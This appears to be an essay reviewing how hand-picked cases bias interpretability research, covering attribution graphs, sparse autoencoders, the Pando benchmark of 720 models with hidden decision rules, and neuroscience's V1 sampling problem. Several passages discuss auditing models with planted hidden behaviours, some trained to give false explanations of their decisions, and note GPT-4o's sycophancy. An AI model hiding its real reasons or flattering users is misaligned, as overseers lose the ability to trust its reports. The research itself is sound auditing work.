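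CHIVE argues that the result is a bad sign for behaviours with obscure causes, since a tool that fails on clean causes is unlikely to succeed on obscure ones. That doesn't quite follow. A model's unspoken suspicion, for example, is absent from the conversation, so a tool might find it in the activations when a reader would miss it. By choosing behaviours that prompt edits can explain, CHIVE may have left out the natural cases on which these tools do best. Even so, its cases are much closer to ordinary use than a preference for submarines is, and the tools didn't help with them.

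### The prompts that researchers try

Circuit methods need a different source of evidence. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for the model's MLP blocks. For each prompt, they traced which features influenced which others in producing a particular output word. They kept the most important parts of the resulting graph, grouped similar features by hand, and tested their account by changing those features' activity in the original model.

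The method worked well on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph included features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin, which suggests that the model identified the state first. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model completed the prompt with "Sacramento".

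In another example, the model completed a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to write a different line that ended in "habit".

Unusually, Lindsey and colleagues also reported roughly how often the method works. They found its results satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word. They call the cases they highlight "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by the limitations of their tools. They present these cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as evidence of how common those mechanisms are.

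The highlighted cases were all successes, so a reader who took them as typical of the prompts tried would estimate the success rate at 100% instead of 25%.

The success rate of a quarter also comes from selected cases, because the prompts researchers try are not a random sample of the prompts people use. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to complete a sentence about the state containing Dallas. Researchers write prompts like that to isolate one step of reasoning and make the answer depend on a single word. This suits the method, which traces the causes of one output word at a time. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why an attention head attended to one word and not another. Researchers who know these limits will probably avoid prompts on which they expect the method to fail, even if they aren't trying to make it look good.

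The success rate may therefore be well below a quarter for the long, untidy conversations that CHIVE draws on. The rate across every word that a model produces is harder to estimate. Much ordinary text is routine, such as the second half of a stock phrase, and a graph of how the model completes one might be easy to read but not very interesting.

The quarter is also Lindsey and colleagues' judgement of their own method, and they say it is difficult to quantify precisely. They had no fixed standard for a satisfying result comparable to CHIVE's measured changes in behaviour. Even in the successful cases, they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. To reduce the risk of fooling themselves, they labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them. This helps prevent a bad explanation of a given prompt but doesn't address how the prompt was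 chosen.

### Hand-picked and random units in an image network

There is no complete list of prompts to sample from at random, but a network's internal units are easy to list. Researchers studying image-recognition networks were asking about hand-picked units well before anyone traced a circuit in Claude.

Feature visualisation, a popular method at the time, explains a unit by generating an artificial image that activates it as strongly as possible. The published images often looked convincing, but sceptics wondered whether the other units in the network were as easy to interpret. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) tested this on Inception V1, an image-recognition network. Participants looked at reference images for a unit, then were asked to choose which of two new photographs activated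 it strongly.

Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with artificial reference images and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit. Guessing would have been correct 50% of the time. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline.

The researchers then compared randomly drawn units with hand-picked ones, most of which came from a list of especially interpretable units compiled by the inventors of the visualisation method. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not statistically significant with either artificial images (*p* = 0.18) or photographs (*p* = 0.59). So the units that looked best in publications were not much easier for people to understand, at least by this measure.

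This is a useful but weak counterexample to the assumption that hand-picked cases always make a method look better. Only ten people took part in the experiment, and a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference. With photographs, participants were already right so often that the hand-picked units had little room to do better.

Borowski and colleagues had also made the task as easy as they could, because they wanted to know how helpful the images could be at best. They sampled the units at random, but took the two new photographs from among those that activated each unit most and least. A unit that responds most strongly to dogs but also moderately to car wheels would look perfectly clear in this test.

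### Every neuron in GPT-2 XL

The surest way to avoid a biased sample of units is to test all of them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, did this for the 307,200 neurons in the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on text. Each explanation was scored on how well these predictions matched the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

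OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Those neurons would still be more than enough to fill a paper with examples, though OpenAI says most of them were not very interesting.

For this one model, the included share *p* is 1, so the choice of neurons can't have biased the result. But we can't tell from a low average whether the explanations were bad or the neurons had no simple explanation. Both probably lowered the scores. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, and scores rose when GPT-4 revised its first attempts. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts, though, can't be summed up well in a short phrase.

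Even the 1,000 or so neurons with the best scores may have been less well understood than those scores suggested. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether neurons were active on all the text that fitted GPT-4's explanations and on no other text, and whether intervening on the neurons changed how the model used the concept. Even the explanations to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the model's use of the concepts.

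### Random features and untrained networks

SAEs were supposed to provide better units than neurons, and by the usual measure they do. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) drew 200 features at random from an SAE trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, excluding features that were almost never active. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, read up to 15 passages that strongly activated a feature and described what they had in common. A second copy used the description to identify which of 100 new passages activated the feature, as half of them did.

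It was right 90% of the time on average. This can't be compared directly with the scores for GPT-2 XL's neurons, because guessing would be right half the time. Still, the average is for a random sample, so descriptions appear to work for typical SAE features and not just for the best ones, which researchers have been accused of showing selectively.

A typical feature of a network that has learned nothing may also have a description that scores well. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of the same models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size, and on the models as they were before any training. They drew 100 features at random from each SAE and had a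 large Llama model describe and score them.

In many settings, the random networks scored close to the trained ones. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and in the largest model the results overlapped.

This seems less strange given what a random network does to text. It scrambles its input, but scrambles the same word in much the same way each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active whenever the word "trainers" appears, which is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also tested a version in which the model received a fresh random input each time a word occurred. This destroyed the link between words and activations, and the scores fell almost to chance.

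To see whether the features differed in ways that the score missed, they measured how many different tokens activated each one. If *q*ₜ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token *t*, its entropy is

*H* = −Σ *q*ₜ log *q*ₜ

*H* is zero if a feature responds to only one token and grows as its activation spreads over more tokens. It increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the random networks. Only the trained model had a group of features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. One feature in this group, for example, responded to phrases about economic development and business.

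Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture more from trained networks than from random ones, but that an average description score doesn't show this. Sampling features at random avoids hand-picking, but if untrained networks can also pass the test, passing it is little evidence that the method has found anything the model learned.

In a related experiment on a trained language model, Korznikov and colleagues compared a normal SAE with one whose features started in random directions and could move only a limited distance from them during training. The restricted SAE had an average description score of 0.88, against 0.90 for the normal SAE. It also nearly matched the normal SAE at rebuilding activations, and matched or beat it in a test of whether changing features could edit a fact the model states, such as which country Paris is in.

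This result depended less on random directions than it might seem. Each feature's final direction had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Within that limit, the final direction can still have a cosine similarity of up to 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in a space with as many dimensions as Gemma's activations typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so a feature can learn a great deal without exceeding the limit.

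Stricter versions did worse. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the SAE explained 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for a normal SAE of the same design. When they instead fixed the patterns that determine when a feature is active, only about 30% of features had description scores above 0.7. The usual tests can therefore detect a severe handicap, but they barely detect a mild one.

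A random sample of an SAE's features also represents only the features that the SAE found, which may not be a fair sample of the features that the model uses. Nobody can check this in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. Some features were far more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models. They trained SAEs of four designs on this data and counted a known feature as found if some SAE feature pointed in nearly the same direction.

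All four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data, which would normally be considered a good result. But three of them found only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best found 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, which real ones don't, so these percentages can't be applied to language models. But if SAEs also miss rare features in language models, no way of sampling from the SAE will recover them. A feature that is active only in an unusual kind of misbehaviour would be among the most likely to be missing.

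## What does success or failure on an easy case prove?

Convenient cases can still be good evidence, depending on what people conclude from them. If a method really does explain one case, it can work somewhere, however carefully the researchers chose that case. But one success doesn't indicate how often the method would work elsewhere.

Failure on an easy case seems to prove more than success does. If a method can't find a simple rule in a small model, we can infer that it won't find a complicated rule in a large one, but only if we assume that a method that works on hard cases would also work on easy ones.

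Suppose 20 out of 100 methods work on hard cases, and an easy test passes 19 of these 20 along with 48 of the other 80. Of the 67 methods that pass, 19 (28%) work on hard cases, compared with one of the 33 that fail (3%). Passing therefore raises the chance that a method works on hard cases only slightly, from 20% to 28%, while failing lowers it to 3%.

Now suppose the easy test suits the good methods less well, and only 12 of the 20 pass. Then 60 methods pass, and 12 of them work on hard cases. Of the 40 that fail, 8 work on hard cases. Both proportions are 20%, so the test result doesn't help predict which methods work on hard cases. The researchers running the test would still see a pass rate fairly similar to the earlier one.

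### Easy for whom?

A case can be easy for the model to perform, easy for a person to describe, or easy for a method to explain. The argument from failure holds only when the case is easy for the method to explain, but researchers usually choose cases that are easy to perform or describe.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe a project in which researchers first tried SAEs on very simple networks that recognise handwritten digits, wrongly expecting these to be easier than language models. The networks had one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons. The SAEs found features that resembled templates for different ways of drawing each digit, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the networks used these templates or the SAEs had merely grouped similar images. To reconstruct the activations accurately, the SAEs needed either about as many features as there were images or many active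 features per image.

The researchers gave up on digits and turned to language models, where they found features for abstract concepts, including some that responded to the same concept in several languages. If they had treated the digit networks as a qualifying test, they would have dropped SAEs before trying them on language models. They suggested that small networks may not form clear abstractions. However, they still had no clear evidence that the language-model features were the "true" ones, and they presented these results as informal notes, which weakens the contrast with the digit results.

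### Hidden rules in 720 models

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, make the argument from failure explicitly. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, each following a randomly generated hidden rule. In one scenario, the model reads ten properties of a car, such as its year, price and horsepower, and decides whether to buy it. A simple rule might be to buy any car from 2010 or earlier. The more complex rules are decision trees that use up to four of the properties. The other scenarios concern choosing films and violating a safety policy.

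The researchers wanted to avoid crediting a tool for something the investigator could have learned by asking the model. They therefore trained a third of the models to give the real reason for each decision, a third to give a false reason based on irrelevant properties, and a third to give no reason.

For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's decisions and wrote a guess at the rule behind them. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other inputs. In most conditions, GPT-5.1 also received one tool's output for the same ten inputs. The baseline investigator received only the inputs and decisions.

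The table shows the percentage of the model's decisions that the investigators predicted correctly.

| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation | Honest explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
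| SAE | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients estimate how much a small change to each property would shift the model between "yes" and "no", and RelP refines the same idea. Both methods improved predictions by about 3 to 5 points when the model gave no explanation or a false one. When the explanation was honest, asking the model worked better than any tool. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any condition.

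A closer analysis of 80 car models suggests why. Whether a property belonged to the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores but only 2% in the logit lens scores, which depended most on which property was being scored. The logit lens could register that the prompt mentioned a leather interior without indicating whether leather affected the decision. This resembles the CHIVE result, in which tools described the conversation but seldom connected a detail to the behaviour it caused.

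Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let *D* be the ten decisions, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, and *Y* the model's decision on a new input *X*. For an ideal investigator,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

where *I* is the information that *W* adds about *Y* to someone who already knows the rest. If the tool adds no information, the gain is zero. The reverse doesn't follow for a real investigator, which may overlook information that a tool provides or benefit from a tool that repeats something it missed. A simple program that knew the rules were decision trees, and took a vote among trees consistent with the ten decisions, scored 78.5% on the models with false explanations. RelP scored 78.7%. So part of RelP's gain may have come from compensating for GPT-5.1's imperfect use of the ten decisions.

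Poor use of the tools could also explain the failures, but Zhong and colleagues have some evidence against this. They had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the investigator. The agent's best version beat RelP by only one or two points, and it found no new kind of useful information when it tried using SAE features, attention weights and other internal signals.

### Is Pando a favourable setting?

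Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that struggle with Pando are unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing real models. Pando is simple for people to understand because each prompt states every relevant property, each rule uses at most four of them, and the answer is a single word.

Pando may not be simple for every method. The SAEs were ready-made for Gemma, and there was no particular reason to expect them to contain features for a rule that the researchers added later. The logit lens reads out words, and "2010 or earlier" may not correspond to any word in the model's intermediate predictions, whereas a planted interest in submarines or risky investments does. The logit lens could therefore fail on Pando and still find some behaviours that are harder for a person to guess.

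Pando's rules vary in depth, the number of properties they use, so its results also allow a small test of whether a method does worse on harder cases. The table shows the results for models without explanations. The property score measures how well the investigator identified the properties in the rule, with 100 for naming exactly the right ones.

| Properties in the rule | Accuracy with nothing added | Accuracy with RelP | Gain in accuracy | Gain in property score |
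|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 6.5 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 6.4 | 23.4 |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 3.6 | 22.7 |

Accuracy falls as the rules involve more properties, but RelP doesn't become less helpful. On rules with one property, the baseline investigator was already right so often that RelP could add little. On rules with four, RelP helped the investigator identify the right properties, but ten examples were too few to work out all the thresholds. Someone who had tested RelP only on the easiest rules would have underestimated how useful it is on harder ones.

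The assumption therefore holds in Pando for a method's total accuracy but fails for its uplift, which is what auditors care about. The logit lens had no similar hidden advantage, since it stayed within about one point of the baseline at every depth.

### Damage to the test model

A method can also fail because the model it is tested on is flawed. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang and colleagues found that some other planted-behaviour models had lost general abilities. They also retrained 80 Pando models from the car scenario that gave no explanations. The retrained models learned the same rules, but from preference pairs instead of demonstrations.

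The original models were noticeably damaged. Their conversation scores averaged 86% of ordinary Gemma's, and a judge could distinguish their written reasoning from Gemma's about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. After retraining, the judge was right only 53% to 58% of the time, depending on the depth of the rule. The retrained models still followed the hidden rules at least 95% of the time.

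Wang and colleagues ran nine methods on both versions of every model. After allowing for the depth of the rule, changes in how closely a model resembled ordinary Gemma explained 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens's success changed. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that had regained the most general knowledge and conversational ability. For the baseline investigator, the figure was 1%, as one would expect, since it never looked inside the model. Circuit tracing also showed a relationship, but it depended on a few models. SAEs showed no significant relationship.

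Some of the logit lens's failure in Pando may therefore come from how Zhong and colleagues trained the models. The evidence is only a correlation with which models the logit lens beat the baseline on. The method could beat the baseline on some models, do worse on others, and be no better overall. There is no comparable reason to blame damage to the models for the SAEs' failure.

The re-analysis also found a problem with how Pando measures difficulty. Among the original models, those with better general abilities had rules that were easier to find, even for the baseline investigator, which saw only ten correct decisions and so couldn't have benefited from a model's general ability. The correlation arose because some complicated-looking rules were really simple. The researchers had assigned the outcomes at random, so a tree might test three properties but give an answer that depends on only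 one. Ten of the 20 rules with two properties, and two of the 20 with three, reduced to a single property. Simple rules were easier to find and also did less damage during training. Once Wang and colleagues allowed for this, the correlation between general ability and success disappeared.

They say this problem doesn't affect their main result, because they compared each model with a retrained version that had the same rule. That removes any fixed advantage from a simple rule, but a simple rule could also limit how much the scores can change, since the model has little damage to recover from and the investigator's accuracy is already near its maximum. Repeating the comparison only on rules of similar real complexity would help settle the matter.

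A single attempt can mislead too. When Wang and colleagues ran the RelP investigator five times on a model whose rule used fuel economy, interior and horsepower, its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%, and it never found the full rule. The best attempt relied partly on price, which wasn't in the rule.

### The argument about toy problems

Researchers were arguing about easy cases long before Pando. In 2023, Stephen Casper argued in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that toy problems, cherry-picked models and tasks, and a lack of scalability had made the field relatively unproductive. Researchers can guess the algorithm for a toy task in advance, but people mostly use neural networks for problems whose solutions they can't write down. If a method depends on such guesses, years of success on toy tasks may bring it no closer to explaining a large model.

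Casper set two challenges so that the people solving them couldn't choose the case. In each, they were given a trained network and had to work out the rule used to label its training data. The first network classified images of handwritten digits by how much they differed from one particular image, giving one label to images that were very similar or very different and another to those in between. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found that the network had learned detectors and "anti-detectors" for that image. Casper called this a clear win for interpretability, although one person, given a hint, had found the rule just by experimenting with the network.

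The second network was trained to classify pairs of numbers labeled by an irregular set of conditions. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network worked but argued that nobody could feasibly recover the original conditions from it. The network seemed to classify each pair by its similarity to nearby examples. Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk" and took it as a warning not to expect networks to contain neat programs. Failing to find such a program shouldn't count against the method if the network didn't contain one.

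One reader replied that toy problems need few resources, are open to more people, and help isolate one difficulty at a time. Researchers can try immature ideas on them and later discard those that don't scale. This is a good answer to the worry about methods that succeed only on toy problems, provided researchers later test them elsewhere. It doesn't help with methods that fail on toy problems but would have worked on larger models, because nobody would test those further. The digit networks nearly kept researchers from testing SAEs on larger models.

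Another defence is that general theories often begin in simple systems. A short essay called *the pea the mouse and the llm* recommends starting with an object simple enough to see in full. Gregor Mendel similarly studied inheritance in pea plants, using traits with two distinct forms, such as round and wrinkled seeds. The idea that parents pass on separate units of inheritance also applies to people, but the ratios he found don't describe human height, which depends on many genes. A toy model might likewise provide a useful concept without showing how complicated the explanation of a large model would be.

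*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes sceptics who believe that nobody can explain neural networks in any meaningful sense. One well-explained network is an existence proof that refutes the strongest version of that view. It doesn't refute the more moderate view that explanations become uselessly complicated as models grow, because that view is about cases that toy models leave out.

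Potts strongly supports interpretability but urges researchers to study problems that matter, instead of using only toy problems and hoping that someone else will apply the methods. His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without finding a circuit. Supporters therefore can't count the episode as a success for interpretability, though it doesn't show that interpretability would have failed.

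### The extrapolator's circle

Both sides need a way to tell whether a result on a stand-in applies to the real target. The philosopher Daniel Steel discussed this problem in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, mainly with examples from biology and social science. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* explains Steel's argument and suggests that it also applies to research on language models.

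Researchers may test a chemical on rats because they can't ethically test it on people. To trust the result, they need to know that the chemical affects rats and people in the same way. But if they already knew how it affects people, they wouldn't need the rats. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. Interpretability researchers face the same difficulty when they don't know the mechanisms behind natural behaviour and so use models with planted behaviour.

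One response is to assume that results carry over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. But Trott points out that the less researchers know about the two systems, the fewer differences they will be aware of, and so the more justified the assumption will seem. Another response is to treat every extrapolation as a hypothesis and test it on the target, but people often use a stand-in because they can't run that test.

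Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the steps of the process in the stand-in, then compare only the steps where the target is most likely to differ in a way that matters. They need some information about the target, but much less than a full account of its mechanism.

His main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds, which cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. To find out which animal better predicted the effect on people, researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first stage was similar in all three, but in the second, mice were very effective at making the poison harmless, while rats and humans were not. Aflatoxins also caused the same kind of mutation in rats as in human cells in the laboratory. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better stand-in without exposing people to aflatoxins.

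Rats also had less of the poison bound to their DNA than human cells did, which suggests that the effect in rats may be a lower bound on the effect in people. Trott notes that this comparison is weakened because the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living animals. Zhong and colleagues similarly treat Pando as a lower bound on the difficulty of real audits, but their argument is based mostly on the judgement that Pando's setting is favourable, while the argument about rats is based on measuring an intermediate step in both species.

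Comparative process tracing could strengthen that second argument. For example, we could ask whether RelP's success on Pando would carry over to Gemma's mistake about randomNum(max, min), where misleading parameter names led Gemma to give the wrong range. In Pando, the prompt has clearly separate properties, changing one of them shifts the model between "yes" and "no", and RelP's scores reflect the size of that shift. The randomNum case differs most in its output, which is a long explanation instead of one word. It may also differ in how well the scores reflect real effects, since its prompt is less orderly.

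Researchers could check both points without knowing the cause of the mistake. They could find where Gemma outputs the top of the range and measure how much more likely it is to output the wrong number than the right one. They could then replace a few dozen arbitrary words in the prompt, one at a time, and test whether RelP's scores predict how each replacement changes that difference. If the scores predict these changes poorly, there is little reason to trust them for the unknown cause. Even if they predict the changes well, RelP could still miss a cause that has a backup, because removing either one alone would change nothing. The parameter names had no such backup, since replacing just one with a neutral name prevented most of the errors.

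In *Comparative process tracing*, a largely favourable review of Steel's book, Russo (2009) points out that showing a cause operates in the target doesn't identify the mechanism there. Several mechanisms can produce the same probabilities. This is a serious limitation for interpretability, because researchers often want to know the mechanism.

Russo also objects that Steel uses "extrapolation" both for generalising from a sample to a larger population and for generalising to a different population, though the two may require different tools. Pando's rules were random, so its 720 models are good evidence about other models that were trained the same way and whose rules were generated the same way. To judge whether the results also apply to natural behaviour, researchers need to know which similarities between models matter. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability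 Research* (2025) proposes "axes of correspondence" for comparing mechanisms in different models. It suggests that one sign of progress would be a classification of models that predicts which pairs share a mechanism, and in what respects.

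## What did neuroscience learn from studying convenient animals, neurons and stimuli?

Neuroscientists have studied convenient cases for much longer than interpretability researchers have, and in at least one area, the primary visual cortex (V1), they later examined what they had left out. V1 is the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. By the early 2000s, most specialists accepted a standard model of how V1 neurons respond to images. Some of them then asked how much of V1 the model described.

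### The standard model of V1

In the 1950s and 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed cats and monkeys simple pictures, such as a black bar on a white background, while recording from single neurons through an electrode. They found neurons that responded only to very specific images. One neuron might fire when a dark bar appeared at a certain angle in a certain spot, and stop firing when they rotated the bar.

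Later researchers expressed this as a formula. Each neuron has a receptive field, a set of weights *K* with one weight for each point in the image and each moment in the recent past. The neuron multiplies the brightness *I* at each point by the weight and adds up the results:

*u* = Σ *K* × *I*

Its firing rate is then

*r* = α *f*(*u* + θ) + *r*₀, where *f*(*v*) = *v*ᵖ if *v* is positive and 0 otherwise

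Here *r*₀ is a background rate, θ shifts the point at which the neuron starts to respond, and α and *p* determine how steeply the response grows. An image that resembles the pattern of weights produces a strong response. Fuller versions of the model also reduce the response when neighbouring neurons are active. This formula describes a simple cell. A complex cell combines two such sums, so it responds to a bar at the right angle whether the bar is dark or light.

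Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* that we know what the visual system does once we can predict its response to arbitrary images, including natural ones. The eight co-authors had all built models like this, and they reported that few such models had been tested against that standard.

Even in the retina, where the models did best, researchers had picked the easier cells. The retina sends its output to the brain through roughly 15 to 20 types of cell, but they had concentrated their predictive models on four with relatively simple receptive fields. For one such cell, a model fitted to its responses to a randomly flickering spot of light explained 81% of the variation in its responses to new flicker. But the new flicker had the same average brightness and contrast as the old, and according to the review, changing almost any aspect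 of the stimulus would quickly make the predictions worse.

### Five problems

Bruno Olshausen, one of the eight, had made a broader criticism with David Field in *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005). They named five problems: biased sampling, biased stimuli, biased theories, interdependence and context, and ecological deviance.

The way experimenters used to find neurons biased their samples. They lowered an electrode into the cortex until it picked up clear electrical pulses, called spikes. This favoured large neurons, whose spikes are easier to detect, neurons that responded to whatever was on the screen, and, above all, neurons that fired often. Estimates of the brain's energy use suggest that the average neuron in primate cortex fires at most about once a second. Yet many studies report rates well above that, even for neurons that have nothing in particular to respond to.

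The effect can be large. In a set of slides from 2004, Olshausen's *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, the assumed firing rates follow an exponential distribution, in which slow neurons are common and fast ones are rare. If the true average rate is μ and the experimenter misses every neuron slower than *c*, then

share of neurons found = *e*^(−*c*/μ)  and  average rate of those found = μ + *c*

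If μ and *c* are both one spike per second, the experimenter finds 37% of the neurons and measures an average of two spikes per second, twice the true average. The missed neurons average about 0.4 spikes per second.

Biased stimuli are a problem because neurons are nonlinear. In a linear system, the response to two bars shown together is the sum of the responses to each one, so a researcher who has tested enough bars and spots can predict the response to any picture made from them. A nonlinear neuron might not respond to either bar alone but respond strongly to the pair. Researchers can't test every picture, because even a patch of 8 × 8 pixels with 64 levels of grey allows 2³⁸⁴ pictures, or more than 10¹⁰⁰, according to the slides. Olshausen and Field proposed using natural scenes because they assumed that the nonlinearities that matter for vision are most likely to show up there. Experimenters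 had been reluctant to use them because they seemed too variable to control.

Olshausen and Field used "biased theories" to mean the pressure to tell a tidy story, which encourages researchers to show where a theory explains the data and to say less about where it doesn't. Editors may add to this pressure. Olshausen and Field suspected that even the division into simple and complex cells might partly be an artefact of how researchers analysed the data. They also doubted the popular idea that these cells detect edges. Computer vision researchers had tried hard to find object outlines with similar filters and, at that time, had failed.

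The fourth problem, interdependence and context, is that a neuron's response depends on its neighbours as well as on the image. Signals from the eye reach V1 through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), and many arrive in layer 4 of V1. But according to one study that Olshausen cites, less than 5% of the excitatory input to layer 4 neurons comes from the LGN. In another study, of 122 cells, adding a background texture around a bar reduced the response by 34% on average. Researchers can't test every possible surrounding either, so they would need to test the ones that occur in natural scenes.

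Ecological deviance is the gap between the standard receptive field model's predictions and what neurons do when an animal sees natural scenes. Olshausen and three colleagues recorded from V1 in anaesthetised cats during several films. The correlations between the model's predictions and the responses ranged from 0.03 to 0.79. Most were below 0.5, so the model usually explained less than a quarter of the variation. This version left out the influence of neighbouring neurons and a fuller one might have done better, but Olshausen doubted that small additions would be enough. A linear model predicted nearly every burst of activity in the LGN and mostly got the size wrong, whereas in V1 it missed many bursts altogether.

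### Where the figure of 85% comes from

Olshausen estimated how much of V1 researchers understood by accounting for two of these problems, biased sampling and ecological deviance. The estimate first accounts for the neurons that electrodes miss.

| Why researchers missed the neurons | Share of V1 neurons |
|---|---|
| Their spikes were too small to detect | 5–10% |
| They did not respond to the stimuli | 5–10% |
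| They fired too rarely | 50–60% |

If no neuron belonged to more than one group, researchers would have missed between 60% and 80%. Allowing for some overlap, Olshausen made the "generous estimate" that they had adequately sampled 40%. The standard models explained 30% to 40% of the variation in the responses of those neurons to natural scenes. Multiplying the two gives

0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12  and  0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

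So researchers understood roughly 15% of what V1 does, and about 85% remained unexplained.

This calculation uses the formula for the mean score over a target population and sets the excluded mean to zero, which assumes that the standard model explains nothing about the unrecorded neurons. If the model worked as well on them as on the recorded neurons, it would explain 30% to 40% of V1's activity. If it worked half as well, it would explain 21% to 28%. The phrase "as much as 85%" in Carandini and colleagues' review is therefore more accurate than a flat statement that 85% is unknown.

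The 30% to 40% is also uncertain. A neuron responds somewhat differently each time an animal sees the same film, and no model based only on the film could predict those differences. Jack Gallant, another of the eight co-authors, reported that one model explained about 20% of the total variation in V1 responses to simulated natural vision. A later model from the same laboratory explained about 40% of the explainable variation, a figure that is higher partly because it excludes the differences between repeated viewings. Nobody had yet built a model with most of the known nonlinear effects and tested it on natural films, so the low scores might have reflected unfinished work more than a wrong theory.

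The co-authors disagreed about how to use natural films. Some wanted to fit models to simple stimuli and use the films only for testing. They had a precedent in Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who worked out the equations for the nerve impulse by holding a cell's voltage at fixed levels. This input was very unnatural, but a realistic one would have been unlikely to lead them to such simple equations. Other co-authors thought that natural films should also guide the choice of model, especially beyond V1, where neurons probably do something more complicated than respond to edges.

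Gallant's group estimated the receptive fields of V1 neurons separately from flashing gratings (patterns of parallel stripes), rapid sequences of natural images, and films that imitated natural viewing. Each estimate predicted responses to its own kind of stimulus better than responses to the other kinds. The patterns that excited a neuron stayed much the same, but the patterns that inhibited it and the timing of its responses changed. Results from gratings were therefore correct about what excites a neuron but misleading about what inhibits it and when it responds.

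The models also did worse further from the eye. In V4, a later visual area, a model of the same general type explained about 10% of the explainable variation. That model did not account for the timing of responses, so the comparison with 40% in V1 is rough. Still, results from the retina alone would have given a far too optimistic view of how well such models explain the whole visual system.

### A survey of nearly 60,000 neurons

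Checking the worry about sampling required recording from neurons without first searching for responsive ones. The Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, used mice whose neurons carried a fluorescent protein that brightens when a neuron is active, so a microscope could record many neurons at once. The survey covered nearly 60,000 neurons in 243 awake adult mice, from six visual areas and four layers of the cortex.

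Every mouse in the survey saw stimuli from the same standard set, which included drifting and still gratings, scattered spots, photographs and film clips. One clip was the opening shot of *Touch of Evil*, which the researchers chose because it has a lot of movement and no cuts. They repeated each stimulus many times, which let them measure how reliably a neuron responded to it. They then grouped the neurons by which kinds of stimulus they responded to reliably. A neuron that responded reliably to films but not to gratings would belong to a different class from one that responded reliably to both.

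The Allen Institute reported the outcome in *These visual neurons don't work the way scientists thought, study finds* (2019). Fewer than 10% of the neurons fitted the textbook model. About two-thirds of the others responded reliably to some stimuli, but in a more specialised way than the model predicts. The remaining third were active at times but did not respond reliably to any of the stimuli. This was the largest single class, and it was even larger in the higher visual areas.

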